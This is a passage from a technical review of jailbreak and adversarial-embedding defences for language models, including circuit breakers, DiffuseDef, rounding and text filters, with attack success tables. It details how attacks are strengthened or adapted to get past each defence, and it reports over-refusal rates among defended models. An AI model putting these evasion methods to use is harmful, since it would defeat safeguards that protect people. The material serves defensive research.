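Suppose "good" is at (1.0, 0.5) and its substitutes are "fine" at (0.7, 0.2) and "decent" at (0.9, 0.6). The box runs from 0.7 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second. Suppose also that a classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first and calls a review positive when the result is above 0. The lowest possible result in the box is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so neither substitute can change the positive label.

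This one calculation also covers every vector in the box, including those that match no word, so it protects against direct embedding attacks that stay inside the box. It scales well because a single pass through the network bounds the output for every version of a text. A 20-word text with eight substitutes for each word has about 10¹⁹ versions.

These bounds are loose, however. None of the three words scores below 0.3, but the method's lower bound is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the method would fail to certify a text even though no permitted swap could change its classification. The bounds get looser with each layer, so they are most useful for small networks trained to keep them tight. They also don't cover words outside the list or added text.

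*Text-CRS* (2023) extends randomised smoothing to cover synonym swaps, reordering, insertions and deletions. According to the paper, earlier certificates for text classifiers covered only synonym swaps. The method represents each kind of edit as a permutation of the words combined with a change in their embeddings, and derives a bound for each part. It certifies a classifier's label, so it could protect a safety filter, but a chat model's whole reply is much harder to certify.

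### Text with an unstable embedding

A detector looks for traces of an attack instead of trying to withstand it. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look for texts whose sentence embedding moves unusually far when a word disappears. GPS ranks the words by the size of the loss gradient at their embeddings, then masks each of the top 20 in turn and measures how far the sentence embedding e moves:

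$$s_k = 1-\mathrm{sim}(e,\tilde e_k)$$

Here ẽₖ is the embedding with word k masked. A small neural network takes these scores in word order, along with each word's importance, and predicts whether someone has tampered with the text.

In one example, an attacker changed "The film was severely awful" to "The film was severely terrible". Masking "terrible" moved the embedding by 0.028, compared with 0.014 for masking "awful" in the original. The averages over 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model were also 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for ordinary ones.

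Masking random words gave nearly the same ratio, 0.026 to 0.013, so the instability seems to affect the whole text, not just the altered words. Tuck and Verma link it to decision boundaries, since a text altered just enough to fool a classifier should lie close to one. The choice of words still matters for detection. On AG News with a RoBERTa classifier, GPS scored 0.845 to 0.895 with the gradient ranking and 0.717 to 0.781 with random words.

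Tuck and Verma report that GPS detected adversarial texts with over 85% accuracy on test sets in which half the texts were adversarial. Where attacks are rare, most of the texts GPS flags would be false alarms, as can happen with erase-and-check. The three attacks also targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about GPS could keep changing the text until it was no longer close to the boundary, or add the sensitivity scores to the attack's loss.

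GPS masks words, so it needs text as input. A server that receives vectors could instead replace each vector with a neutral one and measure the same scores, but Tuck and Verma tested only text attacks.

### Removing a dominant component

Subtracting the mean from sentence embeddings removes a direction that all texts share. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, remove a different direction for each text. Their method, PURE, takes the matrix X of a text's final hidden states, with one row per token, and finds the direction v₁ along which these rows are largest overall. It then removes that component from every row:

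$$X \leftarrow X-(Xv_1)\,v_1^{\top}$$

For three tokens at (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), v₁ is (1, 0), and removing each row's component along v₁ leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). A classifier then pools the rows into one vector and labels the text. The defence removes this component during fine-tuning as well as in use, so the classifier learns to work without it.

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that embeddings spread evenly in all directions leave fewer weak spots near decision boundaries. They report better resistance to attacks on eight datasets, with accuracy on ordinary text comparable to that of other methods. Removing more than one component from the embeddings sharply reduced ordinary accuracy, so the removed components also hold useful information. They also cite a study that found less evenly spread embeddings improved performance on ordinary tasks.

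An attacker can also adapt to this defence. The removed direction depends on the text, so changing the text can change the direction. An attacker who has the model's weights can include the removal in the gradient calculation and look for changes that still work after the removal.

### Cleaning hidden states

The denoising that diffusion models use for images might also remove an adversarial change to a text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, put a small denoising layer between a text encoder and its classifier. They first train the classifier on perturbed embeddings, then freeze it and train the new layer to predict the noise ξ added to a hidden state h:

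$$h_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,h+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\xi$$

The share of noise grows with the step t. In use, the defence makes ten copies of the hidden state, adds one step of noise to each, removes five steps of noise and averages the results. It removes more noise than it adds because it treats the adversarial change as noise already present. The encoder runs only once, so the ten copies take little computation.

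The table shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier on AG News, in percent. FreeLB++ is a later version of the FreeLB training method, and the three attacks change words or characters.

| Training and defence | No attack | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.4 | 10.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.0 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 44.6 |
| FreeLB++ and DiffuseDef | 94.8 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 84.6 |

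The gains are large and ordinary accuracy hardly changes. But some of the improvement may come from disrupting the attacks' search for words to replace. TextFooler chooses these words by removing each word in turn and measuring how the classifier's probabilities change. Random noise makes small changes harder to detect. An attacker could average the results of several queries for each word, or compute gradients through the denoising layer.

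Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, found that nobody had yet attacked a diffusion-based text defence by computing gradients through the cleaning step, although researchers had done this with images. DiffuseDef's results therefore show that it stops several existing attacks, but not how well it would withstand an attack designed for it.

### Rounding and distance limits

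As a much simpler check, a server that accepts embeddings could compare each vector with the embedding matrix and replace it with the nearest token's embedding. The argument for this is based on geometry rather than on experiments with a deployed defence.

After rounding, the model processes only sequences of real token embeddings, so a direct attack can have no effect that some sequence of tokens couldn't also produce. Rounding removes every perturbation that leaves a vector closest to its original token embedding. It also makes most freely optimised vectors ineffective, as attackers have found when trying to turn such vectors into text. Rounding one vector by comparing it with 32,000 token embeddings of 4,096 numbers each takes about 131 million multiplications, roughly 2% of the work that a model with 7 billion parameters does per token.

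Rounding doesn't stop text attacks, and an attacker who expects it can search over real tokens from the start. The server would also have to block control tokens, such as the markers that separate the operator's instructions from the user's message. Otherwise a client could supply the exact embeddings of those tokens, which rounding would leave unchanged.

Legitimate uses would suffer too. Rounding would replace soft prompts with more or less arbitrary text and destroy the content of images, whose vectors don't stand for words. The server could exempt images by accepting only pixels and computing the vectors itself, but a user could still attack through the pixels. Clients who send ordinary token embeddings for privacy would lose nothing, since these vectors round to themselves. (For the same reason, a server with the embedding matrix can already read their text.)

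A less restrictive option is to reject vectors that lie too far from every token's embedding. This would catch attacks that use very long vectors, but a loose limit would still allow many small moves that can add up to a large effect. In the earlier example of 20 small moves, a limit of 0.01 per embedding would cap the drop in the refusal score at 0.2 instead of 1.0. A limit this tight would also reject most soft prompts, so it has little advantage over rounding.

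Yuan and colleagues call for integrity checks on embeddings in response to their poisoning attack, in which added code alters the output of the embedding layer. In early experiments on Llama 2, they changed one number in a dangerous word's embedding by up to 30, so even a loose limit might catch some of these changes. A program could also compare the layer's output with the matrix row for each token, which would reveal any tampering there. But someone who can add code to a model could disable the check or alter the vectors after it runs.

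Developers can also monitor hidden states while the model runs. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes, small classifiers that read hidden states, to detect misuse. In Google DeepMind's tests on cyberattacks, known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tried. Anthropic also bases production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text. However, its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

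### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that developers can't anticipate every prompt that leads to a harmful answer, but can describe the harmful answers themselves. Circuit breaking therefore trains a model so that its hidden states become useless for continuing a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it.

Their main method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. One contains harmful replies, and the other contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, extra examples of refusals. On harmful text, training pushes the new model's hidden state h away from the hidden state h₀ that the original model had at the same point. On ordinary text, it keeps the two close:

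$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max\!\big(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(h,h_0)\big),\qquad L_{\text{ordinary}}=\|h-h_0\|_2$$

If h₀ is (1, 0) and h is (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.6, and so is the first loss. Once h reaches (0, 1), at a right angle to h₀, the first loss is zero and turning h further doesn't reduce it. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts weight to the second until both losses count equally.

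For models that already refuse harmful requests, Zou and colleagues also remove the request from the training text and keep only the harmful reply. If the request were included, the model's hidden states might represent a refusal instead of a harmful answer.

The table shows the success rates they reported on HarmBench, in percent. The hidden-state attack alters the model's internal vectors directly.

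| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Hidden states | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |

The models' conversation scores, out of 10, fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3. The prefilling results fit the theory especially well. This attack skips the refusal, yet the models with circuit breakers rarely completed the harmful answer. The low success of embedding attacks was more surprising, because the attacker could choose vectors of any size.

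### The re-test

Schwinn and Geisler suspected that the embedding attack was too weak and changed it in three ways. They kept the original code, the learning rate and the HarmBench judge, and did no tuning.

Schwinn and Geisler first replaced the original attack's plain gradient descent, which was very sensitive to the learning rate, with the signed-gradient method. They also changed the starting vectors. The original attack started from a row of "x" tokens, and the models often produced the intended opening and then continued with more x's. Schwinn and Geisler started from a sentence that asks the model to follow instructions and presents the request as research on toxic behaviour.

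Finally, they gave the attack more chances by generating a reply after every five optimisation steps, up to 20 replies per request. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any reply was harmful.

| Attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100 | 100 |

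The first rise, about 42 percentage points on each model, comes from a stronger attack, because the method of counting successes didn't change. Schwinn and Geisler report the two changes only together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The new starting text resembles a handwritten jailbreak and might have had some effect even without optimisation.

The second rise, of 43 points on Mistral and 48 on Llama 3, is due in large part to a more lenient criterion, since one harmful reply in 20 was now enough to count as a success. But the 20 replies came from different steps of the attack, not from repeated sampling with the same vectors, and vectors from earlier steps sometimes work better than the final ones. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a real improvement in the attack.

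Judging errors probably don't explain the result. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random replies for both models and found one that the judge wrongly called harmful, but other replies to the same request were harmful. Among 20 replies that the judge called harmless, three were harmful.

Circuit breakers seem to make each attempt less likely to succeed, even though the attack reached a 100% success rate against them. The same attack also succeeded on every request to three models without circuit breakers, so this measure can't distinguish protected models from unprotected ones. With one reply per request, the improved attack succeeded less often on the protected models than the weaker original did on the unprotected ones, where it reached 92.1% and 80.4%. Circuit breakers could therefore help a service that limits attempts, but they would hardly help against someone who runs the model on their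 own computer.

Later attacks needed only text. Alotaibi and Ahmed list one that, with up to 2,000 restarts, reached a success rate of 93% against a model with circuit breakers and 91% against a Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training.

### How to test these defences

Evaluators often check, as a precaution, that an attack works on an undefended model. The original embedding attack would have passed this check on both models, but its results would still have badly underestimated what an attacker could do to the defended versions. A defence can make the loss harder to optimise without removing the harmful answers, so evaluators need to try several optimisers, step sizes and starting points on the defended model itself.

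The attack should also include the defence. Against a defence that adds noise z, an attacker can look for vectors A that work on average over the noise:

$$\min_A\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[L\big(F((E\,\|\,A)+z),\,y\big)\big]$$

An attack on DiffuseDef would similarly average over the defence's noise and compute gradients through the denoising layer. An attack on a server that rounds its inputs would search over tokens.

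Evaluators should sample replies repeatedly and report how often an attack succeeds in a single reply and how often it succeeds at least once in a stated number of replies. They should also report both rates for the undefended model, using the same number of replies. Otherwise, a 100% success rate over repeated replies could mean either that the defence failed or that the test was too easy for the attacker.

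A defence is especially suspect if it appears to withstand perturbations of unlimited size. Schwinn and Geisler doubted the original test of circuit breakers because it gave such a result, though they concede that what holds in other fields may not carry over fully to chat models. Circuit breakers try to remove the model's ability to continue a harmful answer, and if they fully succeeded, no input would restore it. But Chen, Xu and colleagues could make a model write even random characters. An attacker who has that much control over the output and still fails may only need a better optimiser.

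## Why defences on text and on embeddings behave differently

An undefended chat model computes f(E(x)). The lookup E turns the prompt x into token embeddings, and the transformer f turns these into a reply. A text defence g blocks or changes the prompt before the lookup, while an embedding defence h works on the vectors after it:

$$\text{text defence: } f(E(g(x)))\qquad\qquad \text{embedding defence: } f(h(E(x)))$$

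When an attacker sends vectors z instead of a prompt, these expressions become f(z) and f(h(z)). Neither includes the text defence, so making it stricter changes nothing. To use it anyway, an operator must first turn z back into text, for example by rounding each vector to the nearest token, and that step is itself an embedding defence.

Circuit breaking and training on perturbed embeddings replace f with a retrained model rather than adding a step. The retrained model processes every input, whether it arrives as text or as embeddings. A reply filter checks the model's answer.

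### Which defence acts on which attack

| Attack route | Text defence before the lookup | Noise, checks or rounding on embeddings | Retrained weights | Reply filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent jailbreak | Acts, but the wording may look ordinary | Acts, but every vector is a real token embedding, so rounding changes nothing | Act, if the training carries over to new wording | Acts, if the harm is visible in the answer |
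| Optimised suffix | Acts, and gibberish is easy to spot | Acts, since noise may break the suffix, but rounding leaves it intact | Often resist it, though no ball contains it | Acts, for the same reason |
| Vectors sent to a server | Never acts, because the vectors enter after it | Acts, if it runs after the server inserts the vectors | Resist small moves better than free vectors | Acts, because the answer is still text |
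| Model on the attacker's computer | The attacker leaves it out | The attacker leaves it out | Stay in place until the attacker fine-tunes them | The attacker leaves it out |
| Tampered embedding layer | May block the plain request, but can't detect the tampering | Acts only if it runs after the added code | Act, but the change may exceed the training radius | Acts, if the package can't disable it |
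| Adversarial image | Has no words to check | Noise may help, but rounding destroys the image | Help only if the training carries over to image vectors | Acts, because the answer is still text |

To counter the tampered layer, Yuan and colleagues suggest mapping each altered vector back to the nearest token, which works if the change is small enough. They also suggest comparing the package's hash, a short fingerprint of its files, with a known hash. The operator would need to get that known hash from the original developer, because an attacker who uploads a modified package can publish a matching hash with it.

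### Neither set of changes contains the other

Embedding defences are usually designed to resist perturbations within a ball around each token embedding, while text defences are designed to resist edits that a person could type. A model can resist one kind of attack but not the other, as two hypothetical models show. The first refuses harmful requests when every input vector exactly matches a token embedding, and complies otherwise. No text can break this model, but a tiny perturbation to one embedding can. The second refuses every harmful prompt of up to 50 tokens, whatever its vectors, and complies with anything longer. Perturbing the embeddings of a 50-token prompt can't break this model, however large the perturbation, but adding one word does.

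Real models are less extreme, but the geometry is the same. Nearly all the vectors in a ball match no token. A ball of radius r around token v covers a swap to token w only if

$$\|E(v)-E(w)\|\le r$$

The main experiments with continuous adversarial training (CAT) mostly used perturbation radii of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding length. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used the same range to train GPT-2 Small. The squared distance between two embeddings of equal length s is 2s²(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. If both have the average length, a perturbation within the 0.1 radius can turn one token's embedding into the other's only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995, which means the embeddings are almost identical.

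*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured these gaps for all 30,522 tokens of a small model, BERT-tiny. The closest two tokens differ by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differ most, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper certifies radii of 0.001 to 0.002, so no token swap stays within a certified ball.

Some swaps do fit into a small ball. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such pairs often lie close together. But a defence gains little from covering a swap that barely changes the text.

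A larger radius would cover more words, but it is harder to certify. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, computed exact bounds for a small linear classifier of toxic comments. It processes tokens one at a time and multiplies its internal state by a matrix A at each step, so a disturbance to an early token persists. If A's norm is below 1, old disturbances fade, and the uncertainty in each coordinate of the state never exceeds

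$$\frac{\delta\,\|B\|}{1-\|A\|}$$

where δ is the radius and B the matrix that feeds in new tokens. With ‖A‖ = 0.9 and ‖B‖ = 1, this is ten times δ, however long the text. If the norm is above 1, the bound grows with every token.

Training that kept the norm just below 1 made 59.2% of correctly classified comments certifiable at δ = 0.0001, 25.7% at 0.001 and 12.7% at 0.002. But a radius of 0.0001 is too small to cover an ordinary typo, since dropping a letter moves a word's embedding much further on average. A radius of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms.

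Thapliyal also built a larger detector that classifies prompts from their token embeddings, and attacked it by changing the embeddings and by swapping tokens. A positive score means "harmful". Moving a whole prompt's embeddings by a total of up to 0.5 lowered the average score of 20 harmful requests from 3.681 to 3.675, and none got past the detector. An attacker who could swap up to ten tokens, guided only by the detector's scores, got 28 of 30 requests past it. When the attacker could use gradients to choose the swaps, all 30 got past.

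The gradients were therefore useful, but the ball was too small to contain the swaps that worked. The certificates don't cover this detector, because it is not a plain linear system. The test counted any score below zero as a success, so some of the altered prompts may no longer have been harmful. Neither swap attack worked on requests wrapped in role-play templates, perhaps because ten swaps leave too much of a long prompt unchanged. The detector also flagged 56% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, so it may resist attacks partly because it flags prompts too readily.

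### Why no ball contains a suffix

A prompt of n tokens is a table of n rows and D columns. With a suffix s of m tokens, it has n + m rows:

$$E(x)\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times D},\qquad E(x\,\|\,s)\in\mathbb{R}^{(n+m)\times D}$$

Every point in a ball around E(x) has n rows, so the ball can't contain the longer table for a prompt with an added suffix, however large the radius r. A developer could try to get around this by adding m padding tokens to the prompt during training and perturbing their embeddings too. The ball would then cover a suffix only if the embedding of each suffix token lay within r of the padding token's embedding. When r is small, almost no suffixes meet this condition.

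Researchers have therefore observed that CAT protects against GCG suffixes, but this protection doesn't follow from how they trained the model. Fu and Wang's theorem doesn't establish it either, because their simplified attacker only alters examples already in the prompt, whereas a suffix makes the prompt longer. A plausible explanation is that suffixes and perturbations must both push the model's hidden states away from refusal, and that training makes this harder regardless of the method. If so, the protection should be weaker against attacks that avoid refusal in some other way, such as making a request look legitimate. CAT's poor results against persuasive rewriting fit this explanation but don't prove it.

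Guarantees for text also have gaps. Erase-and-check covers short suffixes, which no ball does, but it doesn't cover reworded requests. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that changing a few characters makes the attack fail. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested such conditions with 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources on six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. Erasing more tokens didn't change how often the attacks succeeded, and random character changes made them succeed more often. A perplexity filter detected none of the jailbreaks in 3,000 trials. A monitor that looked for growing signs of harm over a conversation missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. The attackers hadn't adapted their prompts to any of these defences.

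### Hidden gradients

An attacker can usually compute gradients through an embedding defence. If h changes an embedding e, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_e L = J_h(e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{h(e)}L$$

where J_h is the matrix of h's derivatives. For added noise, J_h is the identity matrix, so the attacker only has to average the gradient over several noise samples. Removing a fixed direction v of length 1 gives I − vvᵀ, which is just as easy to use. Rounding is an exception, because its output stays the same until a vector crosses into another token's cell and then jumps.

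The output of a text rewrite also jumps from one string to another, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But this doesn't make the system robust. For example, the loss (round(x) − 1)², where x is a single number, is 1 at x = 0.3 and has zero slope there. An attacker who follows the gradient never moves from that point, but can bring the loss to zero by trying x = 0.6.

SmoothLLM has a similar effect. Random typos change how the tokenizer splits a prompt. One noisy copy might have 22 tokens and another 25, so the attacker can't average their gradient tables, which have different sizes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) works around this by randomising tokens instead of characters, which keeps the length fixed. The resulting adaptive attack was no stronger than ordinary GCG.

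That is some evidence in SmoothLLM's favour, but the attack targeted an approximation of the defence and relied on gradients, which are a poor guide for attacks on text. Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers don't need gradients.

Some embedding defences also mislead gradient attacks, as the re-test of circuit breakers showed. But evaluators have more ways to find weaknesses in a differentiable defence. A defence that rewrites text may score better only because the evaluators lacked a good attack, so a low attack success rate is weaker evidence that it is robust.

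### Meaning and distance

Neither the number of changed tokens nor the distance between embeddings measures a change in meaning. "How do I bake bread?" and "Give me the steps for turning flour and yeast into a loaf" ask for almost the same thing, but they share hardly any tokens and differ in length, so no ball around either prompt contains the other. Paraphrasing defences rely on being able to change the wording while keeping the meaning, and so do attackers who reword a request that a filter would recognise.

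Words with opposite meanings can also have nearby embeddings. In the film-review classifier of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was originally the third-nearest neighbour of "good". A ball around "good" large enough to cover four replacements would have included "bad", so training the classifier to give the same answer throughout the ball would have taught it to treat the two words alike. Certificates for lists of synonyms avoid this problem because people choose the words.

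But a short string with little meaning can move a sentence embedding a long way, as some of the suffixes that Liang and colleagues found did. Mashaido and Das disguised prompts with look-alike letters and invisible characters. The disguised prompts were on average 24.3 away from clean prompts, about 14 times the average distance between two clean ones. However, Mashaido and Das had trained the encoder to tell the two groups apart, and some of the disguised prompts also contained pieces of extra instructions, so the disguise alone might move an embedding much less.

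Text defences can also fail by making a harmful request clearer. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) studied an attack that sends many copies of a request with random capitals and altered characters until one succeeds. Cleaning up the text before the model received it raised the success rate of a single try from 11.3% to 15.0%, because the noise had obscured the request for the model as well as for any filter. Over many tries, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests with or without the cleaning.

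### The same attacks on both kinds of defence

Xu and colleagues ran 13 text attacks against defences at different points in the pipeline. The table shows the average share of previously successful attacks that each defence stopped, weighting every attack equally. Self-reminder adds safety instructions to the system message, Hidden State Guard classifies prompts by a model's hidden states, and Aligner rewrites replies.

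| Defence | Acts on | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Added delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | Prompt | 31 | 91 | 1.36 |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 69 | 58 | 0.82 |
| Hidden State Guard | Hidden states | 88 | 92 | 3.23 |
| Circuit breakers | Weights | 71 | 77 | 0.21 |
| Aligner | Reply | 45 | 39 | 29.68 |

The two defences on internal vectors did well even though every attack was text. The reason may be that hidden states reflect how the model has interpreted a prompt, so a disguise that gets past a text classifier can still fail against a defence that uses them. When attackers wrote their requests to Llama 3 in a cipher, Hidden State Guard stopped all the attacks that had worked, while Llama Guard stopped 22% of them. But when attackers sent Mistral requests translated into other languages, Hidden State Guard stopped only 20%, while Llama Guard stopped 87%.

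Hidden State Guard's average probably overstates how well it works. Xu and colleagues say that defences on hidden states still need tests against attacks designed to fool them. The self-reminder's results show that a text defence can depend heavily on the model it protects. The same instructions stopped three times as large a share of attacks on Llama 3, which had more safety training to build on.

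*MixAT* provides a cleaner comparison because it changes only the examples used in training. It trained several models either on PAP's persuasive rewritings of harmful requests or on perturbed embeddings of the plain requests. Both methods change the weights, so they differ mainly in which attacks the training covers. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

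| Model | Trained on | PAP success | GCG success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No extra training | 45.0 | 47.5 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rewritten text | 2.5 | 52.5 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Perturbed embeddings | 30.0 | 7.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No extra training | 57.5 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Rewritten text | 10.0 | 67.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Perturbed embeddings | 30.0 | 5.0 | 52.4 |
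| Qwen2.5 32B | No extra training | 60.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Rewritten text | 35.0 | 80.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Perturbed embeddings | 27.5 | 12.5 | 42.0 |

Training on rewritten text gave none of the three models useful protection against suffixes. Training on perturbed embeddings helped a lot against suffixes and somewhat against rewritings. Protection therefore does transfer from embeddings to text, but unevenly, as one would expect if the transfer doesn't follow from the training objective. On the largest model, training on rewritten text was no better than training on perturbed embeddings even against rewritings, although the gap of 7.5 points is only three of the 40 requests.

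The study also tried the text defence RPO on Llama 3. With RPO, at least one of seven attacks succeeded for 100% of requests, compared with 90% without a defence and 82.5% after training on perturbed embeddings. But RPO hardly affected harmless requests, and the model still answered 97.6% of them.

### What each kind costs

A text defence uses extra compute on every prompt. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences on prompts and replies, alone and in combination. The most protective combination used guard models with 43.1 billion parameters in total and added an average of 2.16 seconds to each reply from a model with only 8 billion parameters. A smaller pair of prompt guards had 7.1 billion parameters and added no measurable delay.

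Training on perturbed embeddings is a one-time expense for each model and adds nothing to the cost of a reply. *MixAT* puts the cost of one such method, CAT, at about $113 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The bigger drawback is that the trained model turns away many harmless requests. After this training, Qwen answered only 42% of the harmless requests in XSTest. In Luo and Han's tests on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, their recommended combinations of text defences rejected between 1.2% and 8% of the same kind of request. The gap is large, though its exact size means little because the models differ.

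Training doesn't have to have this effect. Circuit breakers caused little loss of accuracy in Xu and colleagues' tests, and Qwen still answered 92% of the harmless requests after training on rewritten text. But if a filter blocks too much, an operator can turn it down in a minute, while a model that refuses too much needs retraining, unless the weights that the training added are still separate from the model and can be scaled down. On Zephyr, *MixAT* found that halving these weights kept much of the protection with little loss of usefulness.

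### The case for each level

The best argument for text defences is that most attackers can only send text. A company can put a filter in front of a model whose weights it doesn't have, replace the filter when a new jailbreak appears, and read the prompts it blocked. The filter also keeps working when the model behind it changes. Luo and Han chose their combinations on older models, and the most protective combination still reduced attack success by 96% to 100% on the two newer models.

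Embedding defences are strongest where text defences don't act at all, such as on servers that accept vectors and in models that anyone can download. Retrained weights are part of the model, so even a user who installs no filter gets some protection. Defences on hidden states can also catch disguised text that a filter can't decode. But they miss some attacks that look like ordinary text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports an attack success rate of about 3.8% against circuit breakers on HarmBench, but about 54% for Crescendo, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns.

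For a service that accepts only text, the evidence favours starting with filters on prompts and replies, because they are easy to adjust and reject fewer harmless requests than CAT does. Training is the only one of these defences that stays with a model whose weights are public, and people can still remove it by fine-tuning.

### Combining them

A system can use both levels and compute f(h(E(g(x)))), with retrained weights in f. Let p_g and p_h be the shares of attacks that get past each defence on its own. If the system blocks whatever either defence blocks, the share p that gets past both satisfies

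$$\max(0,\;p_g+p_h-1)\;\le\;p\;\le\;\min(p_g,\,p_h)$$

If 20% of attacks get past one defence and 10% get past the other, between 0% and 10% get past both, or 2% if the failures are independent. Two defences that each block 5% of harmless prompts might together block 10%.

Luo and Han's results suggest that the failures of different defences partly overlap. Two prompt guards removed 82.3% of attack success on average, and two reply guards removed 83.7%. If the two pairs had failed independently, about 3% of attack success would have remained with all four guards, but 5.4% did. This is a rough check, because the figures are averages over five attacks. Adding a prompt rewriting step and a third reply guard reduced the remainder to 2.6%.

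The choice of defences matters more than their number. A perplexity filter alone removed only 19.2%, about what it would remove if it stopped one of the five attacks completely and had no effect on the others. Methods that only modify the prompt removed between 2% and 31%, even when Luo and Han used several together. All five attacks had worked well on undefended models, but none was designed for these defences, so an attacker who knew about them might do much better.

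Luo and Han didn't include embedding defences or retrained models. In the survey, a combination that did span the levels cut attack success from 46.5% to 5.6% by cleaning the input, adding safety training, steering the model's hidden states and classifying the output. The survey also reports that each layer adds overhead, and that considerably more attacks get through when attackers adapt to the whole system.

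Against an attacker who sends vectors, p_g is 1 and the upper bound becomes p_h. The text defence then adds nothing, however well the combination worked against text attacks. Luo and Han's 97.4% reduction was against attackers who could only send text, so it doesn't carry over to a server that accepts embeddings.
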